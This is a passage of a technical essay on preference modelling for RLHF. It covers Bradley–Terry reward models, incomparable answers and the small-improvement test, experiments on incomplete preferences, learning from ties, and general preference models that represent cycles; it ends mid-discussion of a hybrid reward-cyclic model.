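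Hidden groups matter for a scalar reward model even when they produce no cycle. If every pair has equally many comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate, which is the Borda count from voting theory. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue; the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by 3 votes to 2. But red wins 7 of its 10 votes overall and blue only 6, so the fitted scores put red first.

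The example violates strong stochastic transitivity. Blue beats red 60% of the time and red beats green every time, so the condition requires blue to beat green every time, but it does so only 60% of the time. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) also finds that without this condition, equal numbers of comparisons do not guarantee agreement with every majority.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defends scalar rewards under a different condition, that exactly one annotator judges each pair. Each pair's result is then unanimous. If every pair is labeled, the fitted scores rank answers by how many comparisons they win, so an answer that wins all its comparisons gets the top score. If the labels also contain no cycle, the scores agree with every label. The one-annotator condition is realistic, since many datasets have one label per pair.

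But the guarantee concerns majorities among the labels, and with one label per pair, each majority is a single person. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to each of three other answers. If a different random annotator judges each pair, A wins all three comparisons only 22% of the time. The result also assumes that each answer's score can take any value. A real reward model also learns from similar prompts, so it partly averages over annotators, and the preference for broadly acceptable answers can return. Xiao and colleagues describe the agreement with majorities as largely incidental, a consequence of the cost of collecting more labels.

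For developers who do collect several labels per pair, they propose replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. In the colour example, blue then wins both its comparisons, red wins one and green none, so blue comes first. The method needs enough labels to identify each majority, and it ignores the majority's size, so 51% counts as much as a unanimous vote. It also cannot resolve a cycle, whereas Nash learning from human feedback uses randomised policies to handle one.

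It is also debatable whether a reward model should follow majorities at all. In the colour example, red is everyone's first or second choice, while two of the five people rank blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count favours consensus options like red and smooths over sharp disagreement. This may be an advantage if the aim is to be useful to people on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* proves that RLHF can produce a model almost as useful on average as the best possible one when the answers in the training comparisons follow the same distribution as the starting model's answers. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the difference is extreme. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* likewise finds that a single policy for different types of user should maximise their average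 reward, but that this requires information about who the annotators are.

### Disagreement and incommensurable values

The majority preferences of Ann, Ben and Cara form a cycle, though none of them has incommensurable values. Each converts accuracy, kindness and brevity into points at a fixed rate, and each has a complete ranking. The cycle exists because their rates differ. Whether one of Ann's points is worth as much as one of Ben's is a separate question about comparing people rather than values. Similarly, in the Moral Machine, someone who would save the child and someone who would save the doctor may both be able to rank every pedestrian.

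People may weigh accuracy and kindness differently because no correct rate of exchange exists, because their tastes differ, or because some annotators are mistaken about a rate that does exist. Their disagreement therefore doesn't establish incommensurability. Agreement is also inconclusive, since everyone can prefer an answer that is both more accurate and kinder without having any way to trade accuracy against kindness. Evidence that values lack a common measure must come from how individuals respond to hard trade-offs, which a majority vote does not record.

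## Forced choices between answers that people cannot rank

A person can have no preference cycles and still be unable to rank two answers. Suppose a first-time novelist asks a chatbot what it thinks of her manuscript. Answer A is frank about the book's faults, and answer B is encouraging. An annotator may think both are better than a lazy answer and neither is better than the other, yet not regard them as equally good. The annotator's preferences are transitive but incomplete. A scalar reward model cannot represent them, because it must either score one answer higher or give both the same score. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue more generally in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who writes a goal as a reward function assumes that every pair of outcomes can be ranked.

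*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the small-improvement test, which philosophers use to distinguish incomparable options from equal ones. For example, an annotator may prefer neither answer A nor answer B, but prefer A+, a copy of A with a misspelled name corrected, to A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also have to be better than B. If she understands the correction and still prefers neither A+ nor B, then A and B are not equally good.

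### Why two options might resist ranking

The natural law philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued in 1987 that basic goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common measure before a person chooses between them. Each option offers some good that the other lacks, so there is a reason to choose either, and adding up the goods cannot settle the choice. After committing to a way of life, a person can rank options by how well they fit it, but that ranking results from the choice and could not have guided it.

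In 1986, Joseph Raz used the small-improvement test to identify options that cannot be ranked, which he called incommensurable. He added that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something properly. In his view, a person who is willing to put a price on a friendship does not understand friendship.

Ruth Chang argues that such options are comparable, but stand in a fourth relation, parity, alongside better, worse and equal. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, quote her description of options on a par as "in the same neighborhood of value" but very different in kind. One of her arguments starts with a rude and careless piece of frank criticism that is plainly worse than answer B, and improves it in tiny steps until it becomes answer A. No tiny step seems able to turn two comparable answers into incomparable ones, so A and B must still be comparable,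 even though neither is better and they are not equal.

John Broome argued in 1997 that in these cases it is vague which option is better. There may be no exact point at which a frank answer becomes better than an encouraging one, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. Wang also mentions a minority view that one option is better, or the two are equal, but we don't know which. Only this view is consistent with the hidden score.

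These accounts predict different behavior in forced choices. If A and B are on a par, a small improvement to A should not settle the choice, but a large one should. If the comparison is vague, people should hesitate, and the rate at which they choose A should rise gradually as A improves. If the annotator does not know which answer is better, more information should help her choose.

The natural law view predicts almost nothing about how often people choose each answer. An annotator who always picks the frank answer may have committed herself to frankness. A score would fit her choices perfectly, but it would reflect that commitment, not a measure that existed before it. Another annotator might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A because a different quality decided each choice. This cycle would not count against the view, since she had a good reason each time, but it would not confirm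 the view either, since a mental shortcut can produce the same cycle. The view is about what reasons people have, and its defenders have to argue for it on other grounds. Choice data are more relevant to the simpler claim that people can rank any two answers.

### The small-improvement test with choice rates

Suppose annotators choose A over B 50% of the time and A+ over A 90% of the time. The log odds are 0 for the first pair and 2.2 for the second, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts log odds of 2.2 for A+ over B, or a 90% chance that annotators choose A+. If A and B are incomparable and annotators pick at random when they cannot rank two answers, they should still choose A+ over B only about 50% of the time.

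| Pair | Rate if A and B are incomparable | Bradley–Terry prediction from the first two rates | Best Bradley–Terry fit to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | – | 36% |
| A+ over A | 90% | – | 76% |
| A+ over B | about 50% | 90% | 64% |

If annotators chose A+ over B about 50% of the time, they would violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires at least 90% here, so no model based on score differences would fit. But that rate would not create a majority cycle. Even if they chose A+ only 51% of the time, a score could still rank A+ highest and match both majorities.

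The last column shows how the misfit could harm training. Annotators split evenly between A and B, but the fitted model scores B 0.58 higher than A because A has lost so often to A+, its corrected version. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 1, training would make B about 1.8 times as likely as A. This preference for B comes entirely from including A+ in the data.

The test needs few labels because 50% and 90% are far apart. With 20 independent labels for A+ against B, the chance of 15 or more choices of A+ is about 2% if the true rate is 50%, and the chance of fewer than 15 is about 1% if the true rate is 90%.

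However, a result near 50% would not establish incomparability. Half the annotators might firmly prefer frank answers and half encouraging ones. Nearly all of them would prefer A+ to A, but correcting the name in A would not change anyone's choice between it and B. Asking each annotator to judge the pairs repeatedly would help rule this out.

Ease of comparison, the explanation in Xing's attention account, is harder to rule out because it can produce the same rates in a single person who has a score for every answer. A and A+ differ by one word, so the better one is obvious, while A+ and B differ in almost every sentence. Suppose A and B have the same value and A+ is worth 0.1 more. If an easy comparison multiplies the difference by 22, the log odds of choosing A+ over A are 2.2, so the person chooses A+ 90% of the time. If a hard comparison leaves the difference at 0.1, the person chooses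 A+ over B 52% of the time.

Testing larger improvements would help distinguish some of the explanations. In the example with a hidden score, people choose the improved answer over B 62% of the time after an improvement of 0.5, and 73% after an improvement of 1. Under parity, the rate would stay near 50% over a range of improvements and then rise. But if the comparison is vague, the rate would rise gradually, as it does with a hidden score, so even a detailed curve would not distinguish vague comparisons from difficult ones. Letting people say that they cannot choose is a more direct approach.

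### Experiments that let people avoid choosing

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people postpone choices involving lotteries at a small cost. Because people were willing to pay it, Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that the participants' preferences were "significantly incomplete". Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this conclusion assumes a link between being unable to rank options and wanting to keep them open. A person might pay to postpone a choice even if they can already rank the options.

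In Cettolin and Riedl's experiment, people chose between two urns of 100 balls and won €15 for drawing a ball of their winning colour. They knew the contents of urn A, which went from 100 winning balls to none in steps of five over 21 questions. Urn B had the same contents throughout, which people did not know. In each question they could pick either urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device picked for them.

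Someone who estimates that urn B has 45 winning balls should be indifferent only in the question where urn A also has 45, but someone who can say only that urn B has between 33 and 47 cannot rank the urns when urn A has 35, 40 or 45. Cettolin and Riedl analysed the answers of 35 people, after excluding 20 who had made plainly inferior choices in the first or last question. They found that 48% of the 35 chose the random device at least twice.

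Two further experiments tested this interpretation. When a guaranteed €7.50 replaced urn B, only 10% of people chose the random device more than once, so carelessness about small differences does not explain the result. When the prize for urn B rose to €20, people chose the random device at higher winning chances for urn A, as expected if they hold a range of estimates.

But some people may enjoy randomising, or use it to spread their risk between a known and an unknown urn. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) added a task to separate these motives from an inability to rank the urns. Among the people with the unusual pattern, about half behaved as if they could not rank the urns, about a third as if they liked randomising, and the rest consistently with both. Roughly a quarter of all participants therefore showed clear evidence of incomplete preferences.

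People also randomise without a device. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015), Agranov and Ortoleva asked people the same questions several times, either far apart or in a row, and told them beforehand that each question in a row would be repeated. Their *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022) reports that 71% of people still gave different answers to the announced repetitions, almost always when neither option was clearly better. These people had not forgotten their earlier answers. In *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), Agranov and Ortoleva offered randomisation as an explicit option, and most people used it in most questions, over wide ranges of prizes.

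Economists disagree about how much of this behaviour comes from an inability to rank. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reports an experiment designed to separate the main explanations. Random variation in choice accounted for most mixing, and incomplete preferences for only a small share. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) find that indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences all contribute, and that even flexible models that assume complete preferences often cannot explain the choices.

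### An "I don't know" option

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, has the design closest to annotation. They recruited 639 people online and asked each to make 50 comparisons between gambles. One gamble, for example, paid $11 if a dictionary's word of the day on a future date was a verb and $9 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. Participants also made the same comparisons with only the first two answers available.

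The payment rule resembled reward modelling. An algorithm used each person's answers to estimate which gambles they liked, then picked a gamble for them in a new question. It ignored every "I don't know", but a guess might mislead it, so people who could not rank two gambles had a reason to say so.

People said "I don't know" in only about 3% of all comparisons between gambles, though 39% of them said it at least once. They seemed to understand the difference between not knowing and being indifferent. When both gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know. When the gambles differed, people tended to rank them the same if the payoffs were similar and to say "I don't know" if the payoffs were far apart.

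When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probability, 37% still used the option, so uncertainty about the word of the day was not the main reason people used it. They conclude that people were mostly unsure how much risk they wanted to take. Making the comparisons harder had a larger effect. In another version, which hid some of the payoffs or presented them as arithmetic, 76% of people used the option at least once, and about half used it in the most complicated comparisons.

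Forcing people to choose made their answers less consistent. Transitivity violations rose from 1.7% to 4.0%, although the 1.7% becomes 3.3% if violations involving indifference are counted. Of the violations under forced choice, 29% involved a pair that the person had called equal or impossible to rank, compared with 22% of the transitive choices. Incomplete preferences may explain some intransitive choices, but most violations involved only pairs that people had been willing to rank.

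Nielsen and Rigotti also suggest that up to 98% of people have incomplete preferences. This figure includes everyone who stated a clear preference and later chose the other gamble, which happened in 14% of the cases where people had stated a clear preference. As support, they show that these reversals were most common on pairs that other people could not rank. But a noisy hidden score would also produce reversals, most often on pairs with similar scores, and people might well answer "I don't know" for those pairs too. The 39% figure is safer evidence because it counts only people who themselves reported being unable to rank a pair.

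Nielsen and Rigotti also summarise earlier experiments. The table combines their summary with the results above and shows that the share of undecided people depends strongly on what they can do instead of choosing.

| Alternative to choosing | People who used it |
|---|---|
| Say "I do not know" and let the experimenter choose | about 10% |
| Pay a small cost to choose between headsets later | 35% |
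| Say "I don't know", so that an algorithm ignores the question | 39% |
| Leave the choice of urn to chance at least twice | 48% |
| Randomise in several neighbouring questions | 50–75% |
| Mark some answers as unsure, but still choose | 87% |

People admit uncertainty most readily when they lose nothing by it. Methods that use randomisation also give high figures, probably because randomising appeals to people who like to hedge. Only one design estimates the share of pairs that people cannot rank, and it gives about 3% for simple gambles. The other figures do not measure this share.

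Most of these experiments used amounts of money, which already have a common unit. People can therefore be unable to rank options even when only one kind of good is involved, so an annotator's "I can't say" is not by itself evidence of incommensurable values. People might still say this more often about text than about gambles, because two pieces of text can differ in many ways at once, and Nielsen and Rigotti expect options with several dimensions to be harder to rank.

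### What a label or a tie records

An annotator who cannot rank two answers but must pick one may choose at random, take the first answer, or use whichever quality the question brings to mind, so her label reflects something other than a preference. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a well-known example of the last effect. People rank options in systematically different ways when asked which of two they prefer and when asked how good one would have to be on some quality to match the other. For example, an annotator might choose a frank answer over an encouraging one, but then say that the encouraging answer could be less encouraging and still match the frank one, which implies that she prefers the encouraging answer.

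Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that forced labels also make people look less rational than they are. A person who picks at random between incomparable answers will sometimes reverse her choice, and a system that assumes complete preferences will count the reversal as a mistake. In their model, an AI assistant learns what a person wants and decides whether to act or let her decide, and it has less reason to defer to her if she seems less rational.

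A tie button lets an annotator avoid a forced choice, but her reason for pressing it is often unclear. She might press it because the answers are equally good, because she cannot rank them, or because she doesn't want to reread them. A scalar score can represent the first case by giving both answers the same value. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 people chose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a single utility, and most were truly indifferent between at least one pair of goods.

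Annotators often call ties. Ties made up 31% of the Arena votes that Xing analysed. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six people judge 120 pairs of answers, and excluded one who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. The remaining five called a tie 23% of the time. In 63% of the disagreements between two of them, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner.

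That figure is less striking given that 54% of disagreements would have been of this kind if all five had labelled at random, calling a tie 23% of the time and splitting their other votes evenly. The levels of agreement are better evidence. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.47 over all labels but averaged 0.68 when both people picked a winner. Much of the apparent disagreement about which answer is better is therefore about whether the difference is large or clear enough to name a winner.

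Casu and colleagues' instructions to annotators define a tie as two answers of equal quality, and there was no separate button for pairs that a person could not rank. Arena voters probably also use ties mainly for answers they find about equal, since they declare more ties between versions of one model than between unrelated models. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, people called similar gambles equal and said "I don't know" about dissimilar ones. So if Arena ties mostly came from incomparable answers, we would expect more of them between unrelated models, whose answers differ more. Ties between unrelated models could still include many incomparable pairs.

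Adding two buttons, one for "equally good" and one for "I can't say which is better", would be a simple way to separate these cases. Developers could check the labels by slightly improving one answer and asking the annotator to compare the pair again. If she meant that the answers were equal, she should now prefer the improved one.

Language models that label data in place of people are unlikely to report incomparability unless the instructions invite it. When Casu and colleagues used a prompt that did not offer ties, six models declared a tie in only 7 of 75,766 verdicts. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's preferences and asked questions that those preferences did not always answer. In one task, the models compared bundles of items knowing only how the person ranked single items. All four nearly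 always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained one item and the other contained twenty. Adding the option "not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks, but on one it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option even when the preferences did determine the answer.

### Learning from ties

The simplest technical response keeps one score per answer and adds ties to the Bradley–Terry model. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, do this with a margin α, which the score difference has to overcome before a person is likely to name a winner:

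P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) − α)).

Swapping the two scores gives the chance of choosing B over A, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With α = 0.5, two answers with equal scores tie 24% of the time, and each wins 38% of the time. If A's score is 2 points higher, A wins 82% of the time, B wins 8%, and they tie 11%.

TODO's margin changes what a model learns from a tied pair. Guo and colleagues show two correct answers to a question about the dancer Ninette de Valois. GPT-4 scored both 8.5, but the training data label one as the winner. Direct preference optimization would make that answer more likely and the other less likely. TODO instead moves the model's own scores for the two answers closer together, and makes no change if they are already equal.

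The benefit so far is modest. Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human votes from the Arena. When 17% of the training pairs were ties, TODO predicted 78.5% of test choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for direct preference optimization. Without ties, TODO did slightly worse, at 76.8% against 77.5%. On answers scored by GPT-4, adding ties reduced the accuracy of both methods, though TODO's fell less.

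Pulling the scores of tied answers together is right when the answers are equally good but wrong when they are incomparable. Suppose an annotator clearly prefers A+, a slightly improved version of A, to A itself, but declares both tied with B. Training then pulls the scores of A and A+ towards that of B, and so towards each other. The more such ties the data contain, the harder it is for the model to learn about small improvements.

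### Using several utilities

Another proposal is to drop the assumption that preferences are complete. Nielsen and Rigotti describe an approach, going back to Robert Aumann's 1962 work, that represents a person's preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. She prefers one option to another only if every function in the set agrees. For example, if an annotator rates answers from 0 to 10 on frankness and encouragement, and is willing to give frankness 40% to 60% of the weight, each weighting in that range is one function in her set.

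| Answer | Frankness | Encouragement | Total with 40% on frankness | Total with 60% on frankness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| A+ | 8.5 | 4 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| A, rewritten more kindly | 8 | 6 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

A+ beats A under both weightings, but the order of A and B depends on the weighting, as does the order of A+ and B. The small-improvement test is meant to detect this pattern. The kinder version of A beats B under both weightings, so a large enough improvement to A produces a clear ranking, which is consistent with both parity and vagueness.

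Forced choices alone cannot show that a person has such a set of weightings, because someone whose ranking varies could make the same choices. A developer would need annotators to say when they cannot rank a pair. The method also does not fully capture the natural law view, because each weighting still converts frankness and encouragement into the same points, and only the conversion rate is unsettled.

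A developer could instead keep separate scores and set no weights. One answer then counts as worse than another only if the other is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. Answers that are not worse than any other are called Pareto optimal. Wang objects that this does not identify incomparable options. Two answers can both be Pareto optimal because they are incomparable, because they are equally good, or because one is far better overall but slightly worse on some trivial quality. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal, even though choosing between them is easy.

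Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri (2026) holds in *The Specification Trap* that there is no correct set of weights for values such as liberty and equality. Giving a system several objectives only postpones the weighting, because the system still has to choose one action. It must apply some implicit weighting, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person, and Spizzirri argues that asking a person about every decision does not scale.

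The objection is strong when a system must act immediately and without asking anyone. A chatbot can often ask the novelist whether she wants criticism or encouragement. But it needs a way to detect that the choice is open, and a single score for each answer doesn't provide one. Two nearly equal scores could mean that it hardly matters which answer she gets or that it matters a great deal.

### The objection from dominance

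Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, argue that incomparability itself leads to a contradiction. Their example concerns two careers, but the same argument works for two novelists who each receive answer A, A+ or B. In this version, B is incomparable with both A and A+ for each novelist, and a coin toss decides who gets which answer.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | First novelist gets A, second gets B | First novelist gets B, second gets A |
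| Policy 2 | Both get A+ | Both get B |

Under policy 1, each novelist has a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B. Under policy 2, each has a 50% chance of A+ and a 50% chance of B. A+ is better than A, so policy 2 gives both novelists better prospects and therefore seems better overall.

But no possible result of policy 2 is better than any possible result of policy 1. If both novelists get A+, one is slightly better off than under policy 1, but the other gets A+ instead of B, and those two answers are incomparable. If both get B, one gets the same answer as under policy 1 and the other gets B instead of A. Under the principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Negative Dominance, one gamble can be better than another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. By this principle, policy 2 is not better.

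Someone who accepts both arguments must give up the assumption that A and B are incomparable. If they are comparable, an annotator who cannot rank them is missing something, and it is right to score each answer with a scalar reward model.

Tarsney and colleagues think that a defender of incomparability should reject Negative Dominance, and the model with several utilities automatically violates it. With 40% of the weight on frankness, policy 1 always gives the two novelists a combined 12.0, while policy 2 gives them 11.6 or 12.8, averaging 12.2. With 60% of the weight on frankness, policy 1 still gives 12.0, while policy 2 gives 13.4 or 11.2, averaging 12.3. Policy 2 has the higher average under both weightings, although each of its results beats policy 1 under only one of them. This reply suits people who, like Broome, regard incomparability as vagueness about which complete ranking is correct.

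Several other defenders of incomparability cannot give this reply without abandoning their own view. They hold that nobody is required to choose a gamble if she knows that she would not prefer its result once she saw how the chances had turned out. That view implies Negative Dominance, the principle that the reply rejects. Followers of Finnis, Boyle and Grisez can instead deny that the good of two people adds up to an overall value that a policy could increase.

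## General preference models and the cycles built from UltraFeedback

A set of weightings can represent two answers that a person cannot rank, but not a preference cycle, because if every weighting puts A above B and B above C, every weighting also puts A above C. A general preference model can represent a cycle because it predicts the choice between two answers without assuming that each answer has one score.

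The most direct version is a language model that reads the prompt and both answers together and predicts which answer a person would choose. This takes a lot of compute because the model must read every pair, and K answers form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for 5 answers and 4,950 for 100. The prediction also depends on which answer comes first. Developers shuffle the order during training, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that order still strongly affects the predictions.

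A general preference model processes each answer once, as a Bradley–Terry reward model does, but represents it with several numbers instead of one. A hundred answers therefore need only a hundred passes through the model, and comparing any two afterwards takes simple arithmetic.

### Answers as arrows

In the smallest version, each answer gets two numbers, which we can draw as an arrow from the centre of a plane. If A's arrow is (a₁, a₂) and B's is (b₁, b₂), the log odds of choosing A over B are

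a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

The model computes the score by turning A's arrow a quarter-turn counterclockwise, multiplying its entries by the matching entries of B's arrow, and adding the products. Swapping A and B changes the score's sign, so the predicted chances that A beats B and that B beats A always add up to 100%, and the order of the answers makes no difference.

If all arrows have length 1, the formula gives the sine of the angle from A counterclockwise to B. An answer therefore beats every answer that lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. Three arrows 120 degrees apart form a cycle:

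| Answer | Arrow | Beats | Log odds | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | B | 0.87 | 70% |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | C | 0.87 | 70% |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | A | 0.87 | 70% |

The trained model also multiplies the log odds by a scaling factor, so it can predict more lopsided choices than 70%.

The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of the general preference model. If every answer's arrow is (score, 1), the formula reduces to the difference in scores, r(A) − r(B). All the arrows then end on one horizontal line above the centre, so they span less than a half-turn and the preferences cannot form a cycle.

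Tversky expected that people who form an overall impression of each option would avoid cycles. The general preference model also evaluates each answer separately, but it can still produce a cycle because it represents each answer with more than one number.

Larger versions use several planes and add the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n numbers per answer are enough to reproduce any table of log odds among n answers. In their construction, half the numbers identify the answer, and the other half store its log odds against each of the n answers, divided by two. This is a lookup table, so it doesn't help with new answers. In their experiments, a language model computes between two and eight numbers from the text of each answer.

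With two planes, the model can also represent the pattern that the small-improvement test is designed to detect. Suppose the arrows for A and its improved version A+ have zero length in the second plane, and B's arrow has zero length in the first. Then neither plane favours either side when B is compared with A or A+, so the model predicts 50% for both pairs. Unlike Bradley–Terry, it can do this while also predicting that people choose A+ over A 90% of the time. But a good fit would not rule out that A+ and B are merely hard to compare.

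### The test on cyclic data

Zhang and colleagues trained a general preference model and a Bradley–Terry reward model on each of four datasets of 216 to 363 examples, in which the preferences among answers form cycles. Both models started from Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. The general preference model predicted 100% of the choices correctly on all four datasets. The Bradley–Terry model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

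Bradley–Terry could not have been much more accurate. Suppose A is labeled better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The ranking A, B, C matches the first two labels but not the third. Every other ranking also matches only one or two of the three, so no scalar reward model can exceed 67% accuracy on such triples, and a random ranking averages 50%. Zhang and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry model as behaving like a random guess, but this fits only one of the four results, since the other three are close to the 67% maximum.

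The general preference model's perfect result also shows only that the model can learn and store cycles, not that it could recognise one among answers to a new prompt. The model went through each dataset 50 times in training, and the test used different comparisons from the same dataset. In data where every triple is a cycle, two of the choices determine the third.

### Where the cycles came from

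Nobody had recorded these cycles as choices. Zhang and colleagues built them from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated several answers to each prompt on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers whose ratings would form a circle if the criterion changed from pair to pair. In the example they give, honesty decides between A and B, helpfulness between B and C, and honesty again between C and A. Ratings like these would qualify:

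| Answer | Honesty | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 8 |

A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. Yet each criterion by itself gives a consistent ranking (C, A, B for honesty and B, C, A for helpfulness). Adding the two ratings would also give a consistent ranking (C, B, A).

This recipe works whenever two criteria disagree about a pair of answers and a third answer falls between the two on one of the criteria. Any dataset that rates several qualities separately is likely to contain many such triples, even if none of the people or models that gave the ratings had a cyclic preference.

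The cycles would also disappear if the prompt stated which criterion applied to each comparison. A scalar reward model could then give every answer one score for honesty and another for helpfulness, and fit all the labels. A single score per answer fails here because the prompt omits the criterion.

Shifting criteria can produce real cycles in a person's choices, as in Tversky's experiments, so the datasets are a reasonable test of which preferences a model can represent. They are not evidence that people shift criteria this way when they compare answers. They also do not bear on whether honesty and helpfulness can be measured on a common scale, because the procedure does not require anyone to weigh one against the other.

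Zhang and colleagues add two examples meant to show that cycles can occur even when the criterion does not change. In the first, three answers describe the history of an arts centre in Mississippi.

| Answer | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

They argue that A is preferable to B because it is more accurate, that some evaluators prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, and that others prefer C to A because C is thorough. These are suggestions about what evaluators might think, not recorded comparisons. If different evaluators did hold these preferences, the result would be only a Condorcet cycle. The ratings also fit the earlier recipe, with A above B on honesty, B above C on truthfulness, and C above A on helpfulness. Although they call A more accurate than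 B, B has the higher rating on truthfulness, the criterion closest to accuracy.

The second example, about a school cooking competition, has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues write that some evaluators "might prefer" the answer whose four ratings have the lowest total.

### Results on ordinary benchmarks

A more flexible model could still be useful if it predicted ordinary preferences better. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning tasks. After training on about 80,000 comparisons, the general preference model built on Gemma 2B averaged 82.3%, 7.4 points above Bradley–Terry's 74.9%. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 91.9%, 1.3 points above Bradley–Terry's 90.6%. Both gains compare Bradley–Terry with the best of four versions of the general preference model, which differed in how many numbers they used per answer.

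The larger gain shrank to 1.2 points when Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, trained both kinds of model again on Gemma 2B. The general preference model with two numbers per answer scored 81.0%, close to the 80.3% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for that version, but Bradley–Terry scored 79.8%, nearly 5 points more than before. This suggests that much of the original gain came from an unusually weak baseline. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was 0.7 points.

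Even a solid gain on RewardBench would not be evidence of cycles in people's preferences. Each question has a pair of answers, one marked as better, and a good enough single score could in principle pick the right one. The gain may come instead from the extra numbers per answer making a small network easier to train.

Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to train a chatbot, Llama 3 8B. Their method samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each answer according to its average log odds against the others. If the sample contained equal numbers of the three answers in the 120-degree example, every average would be zero, so training would treat the answers as equally good, as it would with Bradley–Terry. The cycle affects training only when the chatbot produces some of the answers more often than others.

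The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-Turbo compares a chatbot's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's own. It included twelve comparisons, covering two sizes of preference model, two training methods and three rounds of training.

- The chatbot trained with the general preference model had a higher raw win rate in all twelve.
- It had a lower length-controlled win rate in ten of the twelve. This measure corrects for the tendency of AI judges to favour longer answers.

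The chatbot trained with the general preference model gave longer answers than its Bradley–Terry counterpart in every comparison. The gap was largest after three rounds with the larger preference model, when its answers were 65% longer. At that point it scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, compared with 8.26 for the Bradley–Terry chatbot and 8.03 before this training.

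Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model may better recognise the value of comprehensive answers. The preference model could also have learned to favour length itself, which better fits the lower length-controlled rates. A version of the method that adjusts for length nearly removed the difference in those rates (45.6% against 45.5%), although the answers were still longer.

### Combining a score with a cyclic part

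Huang and colleagues show that a general preference model with two numbers per answer cannot represent a cycle together with an answer that beats everything in it. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and D is better than all three. The model represents each answer as an arrow in a plane, and D beats only answers whose arrows are less than half a turn counterclockwise from its own. The arrows of a cycle surround the centre, so they cannot all lie within that half-turn. By the same argument, the model cannot represent a D that is worse than all three. This is a serious limitation, because a bad answer is usually worse than every good one, whatever cycles the good ones form.

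Four numbers per answer are enough for this example. We can put the cycle in the first plane and give D an arrow of zero length there. In the second plane, A, B and C get the same arrow, and D's arrow points a quarter-turn clockwise from it. The second plane then doesn't affect the cycle, and D beats each of the others with log odds of 1, or 73% of the time.

Huang and colleagues argue that for any fixed number of planes, some cycle will leave no room for a clear winner. Their proof uses a cycle whose answers have the same arrows in every plane. But a single plane with longer arrows would produce the same choice rates and leave the other planes free for D, so this example doesn't prove the claim for models with two or more planes. There is still a limit, because a more complicated cycle can use every plane, but the construction just described removes it by adding one more plane.

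Their hybrid reward-cyclic model deals with the problem by giving each answer a score as well as an arrow:

log odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part.

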